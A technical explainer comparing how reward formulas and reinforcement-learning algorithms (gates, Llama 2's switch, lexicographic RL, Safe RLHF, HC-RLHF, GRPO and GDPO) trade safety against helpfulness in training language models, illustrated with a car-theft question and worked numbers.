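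The priority for safety holds between answers that the judge has already labelled, but not always between strategies with different risks of producing an unsafe answer. A strategy that produces a grade-4 answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half gets an average reward of 1.25, while a strategy that always produces a safe grade-1 answer gets 1. The riskier strategy has the higher average until its chance of an unsafe answer reaches about 55%. A larger penalty for unsafe answers would lower that threshold.

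Zhan and colleagues add a small term for the search queries. Each safe query adds 1 and each unsafe one subtracts 3.5, later queries count slightly less, and the total is multiplied by 0.01. Three unsafe queries lower the reward by less than 0.1, far too little to outweigh one grade of helpfulness, so the term barely affects the ordering of finished outputs. Yet when they removed it, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2% to 8.9% on one test set and from 0.2% to 5.8% on another. The query reward arrives at the end of each query instead of at the end of the answer, which may help the algorithm identify the step that caused the problem.

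Model size also mattered. On prompts designed to get around safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an agent trained only to answer questions correctly. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward formula gave harmful answers 48.9% of the time.

A fixed penalty is a simpler way to build a gate. The reward is h, minus a constant c if safety is below the cutoff. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves that if the values being traded can lie anywhere between −M and M, a penalty on forbidden actions guarantees a permitted choice exactly when it exceeds 2M, the width of the range. Helpfulness from 0 to 1 has a width of 1, so c must exceed 1. If the values have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough. Multiplying the forbidden action's value by a positive factor isn't enough either.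 With a factor of 0.1, an unsafe response with helpfulness 0.9 scores 0.09 and beats a safe one with helpfulness 0.05. The preprint has a single author and its experiments concern a very small simulated world, but these results are elementary algebra that anyone can check.

### Switches

A switch scores some outputs on one component and the rest on another. The standard historical example is *Llama 2*. Meta tagged the training prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. *Llama 2* uses the safety score as the reward if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15, and otherwise uses the helpfulness score.

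If the car-theft question carries the tag, this reward is highest for A. If it doesn't, the reward is highest for C, because all three responses score above 0.15. B doesn't come first in either case, because on any one prompt the reward ranks the three responses by safety alone or by helpfulness alone.

The low cutoff was a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that the cutoff missed would have been rewarded only for helpfulness.

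The switch also puts safety scores and helpfulness scores in one ranking, though they are on different scales. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, so it ranks above a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05, which gets 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.15, this affects only safe responses that are nearly useless, and the later steps of Meta's calculation, which stretch and rescale the scores, don't change the order. With a cutoff of 0.75, the problem is much worse, and it explains the table at the start of this section: C fails the cutoff and gets 0.7 for its safety, while B passes and gets 0.4 for its helpfulness.

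The same fault appears in a more recent design. *EvoIdeator* (2026), from Huawei and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, trains a small model to write research proposals. A judge model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and four are secondary (writing, innovation, length and layout). The paper calls its reward lexicographic and says that it imposes a strict hierarchy, with primary objectives satisfied before secondary ones count. The printed formula is:

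- If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of all nine criteria it meets.

A proposal that meets three of the five primary criteria and all four secondary ones gets 7, but a proposal that meets all five primary criteria gets 5, even if it also meets every secondary one.

| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria met | Reward with all four met |
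|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

So the formula doesn't enforce the stated priority, and it reverses that priority near the cutoff. A well-written proposal that meets three primary criteria loses 3 points by meeting a fourth. *EvoIdeator* describes the second branch as a way to provide a denser signal early in training, but the paper and its appendices include no bonus that would rank proposals that pass above those that don't. The training code may differ from the printed equation. Scoring each proposal as five times the number of primary criteria it meets plus the number of secondary ones would always put the primary count first, because meeting four secondary criteria adds less than meeting one primary criterion.

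The reported results don't show which reward the model received. *EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weak scores on innovation and length to the priority on scientific rigour. But the share of first drafts that met the innovation criterion rose from 21% with the starting model to 32% after training, and the largest gain in first drafts was in writing, a secondary criterion, from 75% to 96%. On average, first drafts met about 1.5 of the five primary criteria, and revised drafts met about 3.2. If the training judge gave similar marks, most proposals were scored under the second branch, where all nine criteria count equally.

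### A score that depends on the other samples

All the formulas so far, apart from a Chebyshev distance with a moving ideal, give an output the same score whatever else the model wrote. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write out their reasoning about safety before they answer, using a reward that can depend on the model's other responses. Each training prompt is labeled harmful or benign. The first part of the reward gives points for correct format, adds a bonus for refusing a harmful prompt, and subtracts the same amount for refusing a benign one. The second part applies only to benign prompts. A reward model scores the helpfulness of every response in the sampled group, and each response that isn't a refusal gets the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average, or zero if it is below average.

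The formula gives the highest reward to A, the refusal, if the car-theft question is labelled harmful, and to C if it is labelled benign. Because the formula doesn't include a safety score for the response itself, it can't rank B's general account above C's fuller one.

The other responses in the group can also change how format trades off against helpfulness. Suppose correct format adds 0.6 to the reward (an invented figure), and the group has only two responses. The first is correctly formatted and has helpfulness 0.4, while the second is badly formatted and has helpfulness 0.5. The second is one standard deviation above average and earns 1, while the first earns 0.6 for its format. If a third response with helpfulness 0 joins the group, the average falls and the spread grows, so the first earns 0.6 + 0.46 = 1.06 and the second earns 0.93. Adding a response worse than both has reversed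 their order, so no single ordering of responses can describe this reward.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method breaks the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness, and for some models it nearly does. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the success rate of attacks on one test of disguised harmful requests fell from 27% to 0.3%, and the score on grade-school mathematics rose by 2.9 points. But Qwen's accuracy on benign questions that look harmful fell from 96% to 93%, and the mathematics score of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B fell by 8.3 points.

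### What the best possible policy does with the score

*Llama 2* and Zhan et al. both subtract the usual penalty from the average reward. This penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If each output's reward is fixed, the known formula for the optimal policy under this penalty takes a few lines to derive.

Take one prompt. Write r(y) for the reward of output y, π₀(y) for its probability under the starting model and π(y) for its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). So the objective is the average over π of

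r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now define a candidate policy π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

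The optimal policy therefore ranks outputs by r(y) + β ln π₀(y), the reward plus an adjustment for how likely the starting model was to produce the output. This gives one ordering per prompt, whether r combines the scores with a sum, a product, a gate or a switch. The relative odds of two outputs depend only on those two outputs, so they would stay the same if a filter blocked a third output and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

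A gate in the reward therefore makes failing outputs less likely relative to passing ones but doesn't rule them out. With the 0.75 gate, B earns 0.4 and C earns 0. If β is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of B against C by e⁴, or about 55. If C was more than about 55 times as likely as B in the starting model, it will still be more likely after training. Only a reward of minus infinity, or a filter outside the model, brings the probability of an unsafe output to zero.

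The strength of the handicap depends on the safety reward's multiplier and on β. In SafeSearch, the worst well-formatted safe answer beats an unsafe one by 2.5 points, before the query term. In the main runs, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by 0.5 and set β to 0.01, which makes the factor e¹²⁵. In their GRPO runs they used 0.1 and 0.05, which makes it e⁵, or about 148. The handicap should therefore be far weaker in the GRPO runs, according to the formula for π*. But the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO was about as safe, with 1.0% harmful answers on the first test set against 2.2% in the main runs. The formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect here because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and both runs may have stopped short of their optimum.

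The adjustment for the starting model also depends on whether an output means an exact wording or a kind of response, such as a refusal or a general overview. Any exact wording of a long response is extremely improbable, so the probabilities of two responses of different lengths can easily differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ under the starting model. With β at 0.01, that shifts their relative scores by a full point, as much as the whole range of OpenAI's reward. For most purposes it is more useful to compare kinds of response by their total starting probabilities, which usually differ much less because there are vastly more long wordings than short ones.

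The ordering can differ between prompts. *Llama 2*'s tag makes it follow safety on some prompts and helpfulness on others. If a researcher lists the options in the prompt, each menu makes a different prompt, with its own starting probabilities and possibly its own rewards. A model could therefore be optimal for each prompt and still choose B from one menu and C from a smaller one that also includes B.

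## Can reinforcement learning make one objective come before another?

Reinforcement learning can put one objective ahead of another without combining the rewards into a single number. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each reward and consults the estimates in order of importance. This gives the same result as a threshold filter when the system makes only one choice and the scores are known, but it can fail badly on tasks that take many steps. A common alternative for language models is to limit the average harm of their outputs, which can leave many individual outputs over the limit.

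### A value for each objective

An objective here is the total of one reward component over a whole task. Each entry in Q-learning's table estimates the total the system can expect if it takes a given action and then acts as well as possible. Q-learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t, where γ is a number just below 1. The method relies on the Bellman optimality equation, under which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next situation. The algorithm can therefore correct each estimate using the next one, working backwards from the reward.

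In 1998 Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted Q-learning to objectives with an order of importance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this method and its later variants under the name thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. In each situation, the algorithm does the following:

1. It learns a value for every action under the most important objective.
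2. It clips each value at that objective's threshold, so that all values above the threshold count as equal.
3. It keeps the actions with the highest clipped value. If several actions reach the threshold, they all stay. If none does, only the best remains.
4. It passes those actions to the next objective and repeats the process. The values for this objective assume that future actions will also be acceptable to the objectives before it.
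5. It takes the action with the highest value on the last objective, which has no threshold.

For the car-theft question, each whole response counts as one action, and no further actions follow. With a safety threshold of 0.75, the algorithm caps the safety scores of A and B at 0.75. C's score stays at 0.7, so the algorithm drops C. It then chooses B, which is more helpful than A. This is the same as applying the fixed-threshold filter and choosing the safest response if none reaches the threshold.

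Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of values with a neural network to drive a simulated car, putting safety ahead of traffic rules and comfort. Such networks often learn inaccurate values, which makes a fixed threshold hard to set. Li and Czarnecki therefore kept every action whose value was within a set margin, or slack, of the best available action's value. Because this threshold is relative, the choice between two actions can depend on which others are available.

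### Why it can fail over many steps

The Bellman equation doesn't hold for clipped values. Suppose the threshold is 5, an action gives a reward of -1, and the best total reward available afterwards is 8. The action's true value is 7, which meets the threshold. But the method of Gábor and colleagues caps the later total at 5, calculates that the action is worth 4, and treats it as failing. Li and Czarnecki point out that the update replaces an inequality with an equation, so its estimates can be too low.

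Choices that each look acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable total. An action's value on the most important objective is calculated as if the system will pursue that objective as well as possible from then on. At the next step, however, the system again treats any acceptable action as good enough and uses the next objective to choose among them. Li and Czarnecki warn that policies chosen with fixed thresholds "can be arbitrarily bad", even when a policy that meets the threshold exists. For their own version, they bound the loss at the slack divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, a slack of 0.1 at each step can reduce the total value by up to 10.

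Tercan and Prabhu show both problems in a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, and the square between them carries a penalty of 5. A detour to the right avoids the penalty but takes four steps instead of two. The most important objective is to reach the goal, which gives a reward only on arrival, and the other is to avoid penalties. The system should take the detour, since it meets both objectives. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and γ is 0.9.

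- With clipped values, only the step onto the goal can reach the threshold. Discounting makes every earlier step worth less, so the shortest route always wins and the penalty never counts. The system walks straight through the penalty square.
- Without discounting, every step that leaves the goal reachable has the same value. All of them are acceptable, so the system can wander around the penalty-free squares and never arrive.
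- With a slack, the first step of the detour is worth 0.729 and the direct step 0.9, so the slack has to be at least 0.171. On the last square before the goal, walking into the wall and staying put is worth 0.9, only 0.1 less than finishing. A slack large enough for the detour therefore lets the system walk into the wall forever.

A slack can allow the detour and rule out the wall only if γ is below about 0.62, but researchers normally set γ close to 1. Varying the threshold by square could help, but choosing the right values would require already knowing much of the solution.

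Tercan and Prabhu cite successes for the method on tasks where the last objective was to finish quickly, which pushes the system towards the goal anyway. They also cite a 2011 finding by Vamplew and colleagues that it failed on tasks where the most important reward arrives in several parts, because the algorithm ignores the reward it has already collected. A chat model whose whole answer counts as one action avoids these problems, but an agent that runs several searches before answering could have all of them.

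### Changing the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, adjust the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network) along the gradient, the direction that most increases expected total reward. They don't need a table of values to choose actions.

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm computes a gradient for each objective and moves the policy in the direction that raises the most important objective still below its threshold. If that move would lower a more important objective, the algorithm adjusts the direction until it wouldn't, and stops if no suitable direction exists. A move at right angles to an objective's gradient is harmless only if the step is infinitely small, so the algorithm adjusts the direction slightly further to leave a margin. Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps raise the current objective without lowering the more important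 ones, provided that every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks.

In a maze where reaching the goal was the first priority, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding penalties took priority over speed, 7 of 10 runs did. This improves on the Q-learning versions, which can't solve these tasks, but a method that failed in most runs on one small grid is far from a dependable way to enforce safety. On a third task, with six objectives, the method worked only with a well-chosen margin.

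The threshold now applies to the policy's expected total instead of to each action. This removes the conflict between steps that the Q-learning versions got stuck on. It also lets a policy meet the threshold by mixing good and bad outcomes.

### Strict priority

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) rank rewards by priority without using thresholds. They look for a policy that maximizes the top-priority reward and, among the policies that do so, maximizes the next one. For the car-theft question, such a policy always gives A.

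Their value-based algorithm keeps the actions within a small tolerance of the best on the top-priority reward, then repeats this for each later reward. They prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, there are finitely many situations and actions and the system keeps trying every action in every situation. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which a developer usually can't know in advance. (This condition makes more sense if it covers only actions whose values differ, because read literally it rules out ties, the only cases where a lower-priority reward would matter.) With a larger tolerance, the loss on each of the top two rewards is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, the same expression as in Li and Czarnecki's bound.

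The policy-gradient algorithm by Skalse and colleagues raises the top-priority reward first. It then raises the next reward on a slower schedule, while a penalty keeps the first near the level it has reached. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, and the priority comes from how the weights change during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm has the same convergence guarantee as the single-reward algorithm it is built on. That guarantee may cover only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

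They compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, which maximise reward subject to a limit on some measure of cost. Each algorithm ran ten times in each of three simulated environments:

- In a pole-balancing task, the lexicographic algorithms were all quite safe. The value-based one earned the most reward of the safe methods, but the two policy-gradient ones earned less than two of the constrained methods.
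- In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based algorithm was the safest and earned nothing. The policy-gradient ones earned the most reward, with safety similar to that of two constrained methods.
- At a busy road intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, yet they still got better at reaching the destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the algorithms went on to improve the lower-priority reward. This is a drawback for a safety objective because strict priority sets no minimum standard. When training can't make the car any safer, it goes on to make the car better at reaching its destination, even if the car is still unsafe.

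Convergence proofs also don't show how much reward a system loses while it learns. In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) bound this loss, called regret, and describe their result as the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning with several objectives. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes (complete attempts at the task), so quadrupling the episodes doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode. The bound is weaker for lower-priority objectives because, for the i-th objective, it includes the factor 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1), where λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. If λ is 2, the factors for the top three objectives are 1, 3 and 7.

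The result assumes that rewards and transitions between situations are linear functions of known features. If this is only approximately true, the bound gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks to zero. We can therefore infer little from the analysis about training a large neural network.

### When preferences need more than one number

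In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask which preferences require a vector of rewards. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which concerns choices between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the two axioms below, a single number for each outcome is enough to represent them, and the best lottery is the one with the highest average.

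- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

In 1954 Hausner proved that preferences can still be represented by expected utilities without assuming continuity, but each outcome may need a list of numbers, compared lexicographically, and his theorem doesn't fix the list's length. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which assumes there is an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They keep continuity among safe outcomes and prove that two numbers per outcome are then enough. The lottery with the higher probability of avoiding the disaster is always preferred, and expected utility matters only when those probabilities are equal.

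Under a fixed penalty like SafeSearch's, a strategy that sometimes produced an unsafe answer could get a higher average reward than one that never did. With a larger penalty, unsafe answers would have to be rarer for this to happen, but no finite penalty rules it out.

Developers may not want such preferences. Estimated risks, like detailed safety scores, are almost never exactly equal, so a system that followed Safety First would almost never consider helpfulness. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

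They also extend the theory to tasks with many steps. If the problem is finite and all the rewards are discounted, some fixed policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting point, just as with a single reward. In constrained problems, by contrast, the best policy may depend on where the task starts and may need to choose at random.

### A limit on the average

The car-theft question shows why a constrained policy might randomise. Suppose a developer wants the highest average helpfulness while keeping average safety at 0.75 or above. A policy that always gives B qualifies, with average safety 0.8 and helpfulness 0.4. A policy that gives C three-quarters of the time and A otherwise also qualifies, with average safety 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.75, and its average helpfulness is higher, at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

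| Requirement | Best policy | Average safety | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output has safety of at least 0.75 | Always B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average safety is at least 0.75 | C 75% of the time, A 25% | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Highest safety, then helpfulness | Always A | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A policy can meet this limit while most of its outputs fall below it, as with a gate applied to averages. Here three-quarters of the outputs have a safety score of 0.7, and a filter on each output would discard those. The limit on the average also violates independence. The mixture is better than always giving A, which is less helpful, and better than always giving C, which breaks the limit. Under expected utility, a mixture can't be better than both of the options it mixes.

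In practice the average usually covers many prompts, which loosens the limit further. Suppose half the prompts are harmless questions on which every answer has a safety score of 1, and the other half are the car-theft question. A policy that always answers the car-theft question with C has an average safety score of 0.85, so it meets the limit without ever using A. It would meet the limit even if its answer to that question scored only 0.5.

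Algorithms usually enforce such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight they adjust during training. In the general form given in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the algorithm maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), where r is the reward, c is a measure of harm, d is the limit and λ is the multiplier. In the example, this becomes h + λ(s − 0.75), where h is helpfulness and s is safety. The algorithm raises λ when average safety is below 0.75 and lowers it, though never below zero, when average safety is above 0.75.

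For any fixed λ, this score is a weighted sum, so C scores highest when λ is below 4, A scores highest when λ is above 4, and B never does. The best policy can mix A and C and meet the limit exactly only when λ is exactly 4, where the two tie. Training finds the value of λ for the limit the developer chooses.

Nothing makes a real training run settle on exact proportions of A and C, and λ may rise and fall around 4 while the policy switches between them. A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the switching smoother, because the probability of each response then changes gradually with λ.

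A limit on average harm restricts every output in one special case, when harm can't be negative and the limit is zero. A single harmful output then pushes the average over the limit.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied constrained training to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, normally trains one reward model on people's comparisons of responses. Safe RLHF collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, and uses a moving average of recent costs to check whether the model is over the limit. The method divides the combined score by 1 + λ so that the weights on helpfulness and harm add up to 1.

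Safe RLHF requires the average cost to be at most zero, which still allows some harmful outputs. Its cost model gives harmless responses negative scores, so a very harmless answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

A model can also meet the limit by luck on its training samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains the model on the rest, requiring its average cost plus a margin for uncertainty to stay within the limit. It then uses the model's answers to the reserved prompts to calculate an upper bound on the model's true average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

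The algorithm returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the average in the final test follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with many prompts, and that users' prompts resemble those in the test. It also measures harm by the cost model's scores, so the guarantee does not cover harm that the cost model misses.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ at 10% and found no failures. A method that failed 10% of the time would complete 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the failure rate was below 10% in that setting. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe models. They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest,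 but there was only one run at each limit, so the difference could be chance.

GPT-4, used as an outside judge, also favored HC-RLHF over Safe RLHF. On 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, and it rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29. The rest were ties. In a separate comparison across three base models, HC-RLHF's own cost model classed between 97% and 99% of its responses as safe and the rest as harmful. A guarantee about the average allows some harmful responses.

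A limit on the whole distribution of harm would be closer to a filter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD that replaces the limit on average harm with a dominance condition. The simplest such condition requires that the trained model exceed each level of harm no more often than a reference does. If the reference always gave B, the mixture of A and C would fail, because it often produces an output less safe than B.

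### Priority in the training pairs

Another approach puts the priority into the training data. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces Self-Priority Alignment, which trains a model on pairs of its own responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved version. After filtering out unreliable examples, the method marks the more harmless response in each pair as preferred, or the more helpful one if the two tie on harmlessness. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the others. Another version uses honesty in place of harmlessness.

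Huang and colleagues say they aim to meet a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but the pairs contain no threshold. With the car-theft scores, training on the pairs would teach the model to prefer A to B and B to C, whereas a threshold of 0.75 would favour B.

Two other design choices weaken the priority. First, the filter keeps a prompt only if the improved response scores higher than all the others on both measures. A weighted sum would therefore rank the improved response first, as a lexicographic order does, and the two scores can conflict only in pairs of original responses. Second, the training formula weights each pair based on the difference between the two responses' total scores. If one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6, the lexicographic rule ranks the first response higher. But both total 13, so the pair gets zero weight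 and has no effect on training.

The method improved both scores on prompts like those it trained on. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B's average harmlessness score rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. Another method, which gave harmlessness nine times the weight of helpfulness, also reached 9.90 for harmlessness but only 6.17 for helpfulness. However, that method's results were erratic. It scored 9.30 for harmlessness when harmlessness and helpfulness were weighted 8 to 2, lower than the 9.87 it reached at 6 to 4, so small differences in this comparison may be noise.

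Results on unfamiliar prompts were mixed. On a set of attempts to get around safety training, harmlessness rose from 9.07 to 9.80 and helpfulness from 4.99 to 6.35. On another set, WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. Huang and colleagues also trained a variant on the same kind of pairs with a standard training formula that doesn't use their weights. It scored higher on WildGuard for both harmlessness (9.57) and helpfulness (6.25), so the weights may have lowered both scores there.

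A lexicographic order that puts harmlessness first could make a model more harmless and less helpful, but so could a weighted sum with a high weight on harmlessness. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see what the model does when a small loss of harmlessness would bring a large gain in helpfulness, which average scores don't show.

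## How does the training algorithm change what each reward counts for?

The training algorithm changes how much weight each component of a developer's reward formula carries. GRPO compares each output only with the others sampled for the same prompt, so a component counts in proportion to how much it varies among them. A component with the same value in every one of those outputs has no effect. Newer algorithms rescale each component before adding them together, which evens out their influence but can also change which output training favours.

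### Weight times spread

Suppose GRPO samples G outputs for a prompt and the reward is a weighted sum of n components. Write r_k(j) for output j's score on component k, and w_k for that component's weight. The total is

R(j) = w₁r₁(j) + … + wₙrₙ(j).

The advantage is the total minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's totals, σ_R. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the components separate:

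A(j) = [w₁(r₁(j) − mean r₁) + … + wₙ(rₙ(j) − mean rₙ)] / σ_R.

Now write σ_k for the standard deviation of component k within the group, and z_k(j) for the number of standard deviations by which output j beats the group's mean on it. Each bracket then equals σ_k z_k(j), which gives

A(j) = [w₁σ₁z₁(j) + … + wₙσₙzₙ(j)] / σ_R.

A component's working weight is therefore its written weight times its spread. If the three car-theft responses formed a group, the standard deviation would be 0.1 for safety and about 0.4 for helpfulness. With equal written weights, helpfulness would count about four times as much as safety.

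If every output in the group has the same score on a component, σ_k is zero and the component contributes nothing, however large its weight. This happens often. In the tool-calling runs in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), correctness varied within 61% of groups during the first ten steps but later within only about 10%. In the other 90%, the model could learn only from the format reward.

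*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains language models that fill in several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and another for speed. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the advantage depends only on speed, so training favours the fastest wrong answer. Hu and colleagues skip a question unless at least one answer is correct and the speeds differ enough. Without this filter, a run on grade-school maths problems improved more slowly and eventually collapsed.

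Dividing by σ_R preserves the balance between components within a group but changes it between groups. Suppose a developer used Mistral's scores in GRPO's original form, with 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for keeping to one language. In one group of four well-formatted outputs, two are correct and none earns the language bonus, so the totals are 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1. In another group, all four are correct and two earn the bonus, so the totals are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The advantages are +0.87 and −0.87 in both groups. The language bonus is worth a ninth of a correct answer, but it produces advantages in the second group as large as those correctness produces in the first.

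### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia start with the smallest case, which has two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by G − 1) is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. In another group, the second output earns both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change, and the second output gets no more credit for earning both rewards than for earning one.

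Their algorithm, GDPO, normalises each reward before adding. It has three steps:

1. For each reward, z_k(j) = (r_k(j) − mean r_k) / σ_k, with the mean and standard deviation taken within the group.
2. For each output, A(j) = w₁z₁(j) + … + wₙzₙ(j).
3. The final advantage is (A(j) − m) / (s + ε), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of A over all the outputs in the training batch, which covers many prompts, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

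When the second output earns both rewards, each reward now contributes −0.71 to the first output's sum and 0.71 to the second's, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. When it earns only one, the sums stay at −0.71 and 0.71. The z-scores in each group add up to zero, so m is also zero, and the batch step only divides every output's advantage by the same number, which preserves the two-to-one ratio. The step also keeps advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and without it some of the Nvidia runs failed to converge.

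GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between outputs. Liu and colleagues give an example with three outputs that each total 1, where the first two earn only reward A and the third earns only reward B. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for reward A, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for reward B. With equal weights these cancel, so all three outputs get a combined advantage of zero, as under GRPO. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but not of their equally weighted sum.

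GDPO also changes what a weight means. In a plain sum, w_k is the value of one point of reward, but in GDPO it is the value of one standard deviation, so multiplying a reward by ten has no effect. If a developer prioritizes correctness by setting its reward at 0.9 and the reward for format at 0.1, but leaves every w_k at 1, GDPO removes that priority.

Rare failures also receive large penalties. Suppose 8 of 16 outputs are correct and only one is badly formatted, with both rewards 0 or 1. The bad format scores −3.75, while a correct answer scores 0.97 and a wrong one −0.97. If the badly formatted answer is correct, its advantage before the batch step is −2.78, compared with −0.72 for a wrong answer in good format, even though the plain sum of rewards is the same for both.

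For the car-theft responses with equal weights, the choice of algorithm changes the favourite:

| Response | Safety, in standard deviations | Helpfulness, in standard deviations | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.91 | −0.87 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| C | −1.00 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

GRPO strongly favours C. GDPO narrowly favours A, and it makes only B less likely.

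### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must request an outside program by name and supply the right inputs. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, input names and input values match a reference. The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four outputs per question and five runs per algorithm. They tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard set of tool-calling tasks.

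| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

In the third row, training without the division eliminated even the little format compliance the model started with. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The formula suggests a more specific cause, which they don't test. Correctness has six times the range of format, so advantages are small in a group where only format varies. The division enlarges those advantages, and without it such groups have little influence on the model.

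GDPO's lead over ordinary GRPO is smaller, and later comparisons only partly support it. Zhai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a newer version of the leaderboard. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.3 points on one group of tests and 2.3 on another. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it led by 0.6 points on the first group and trailed by about half a point on the second.

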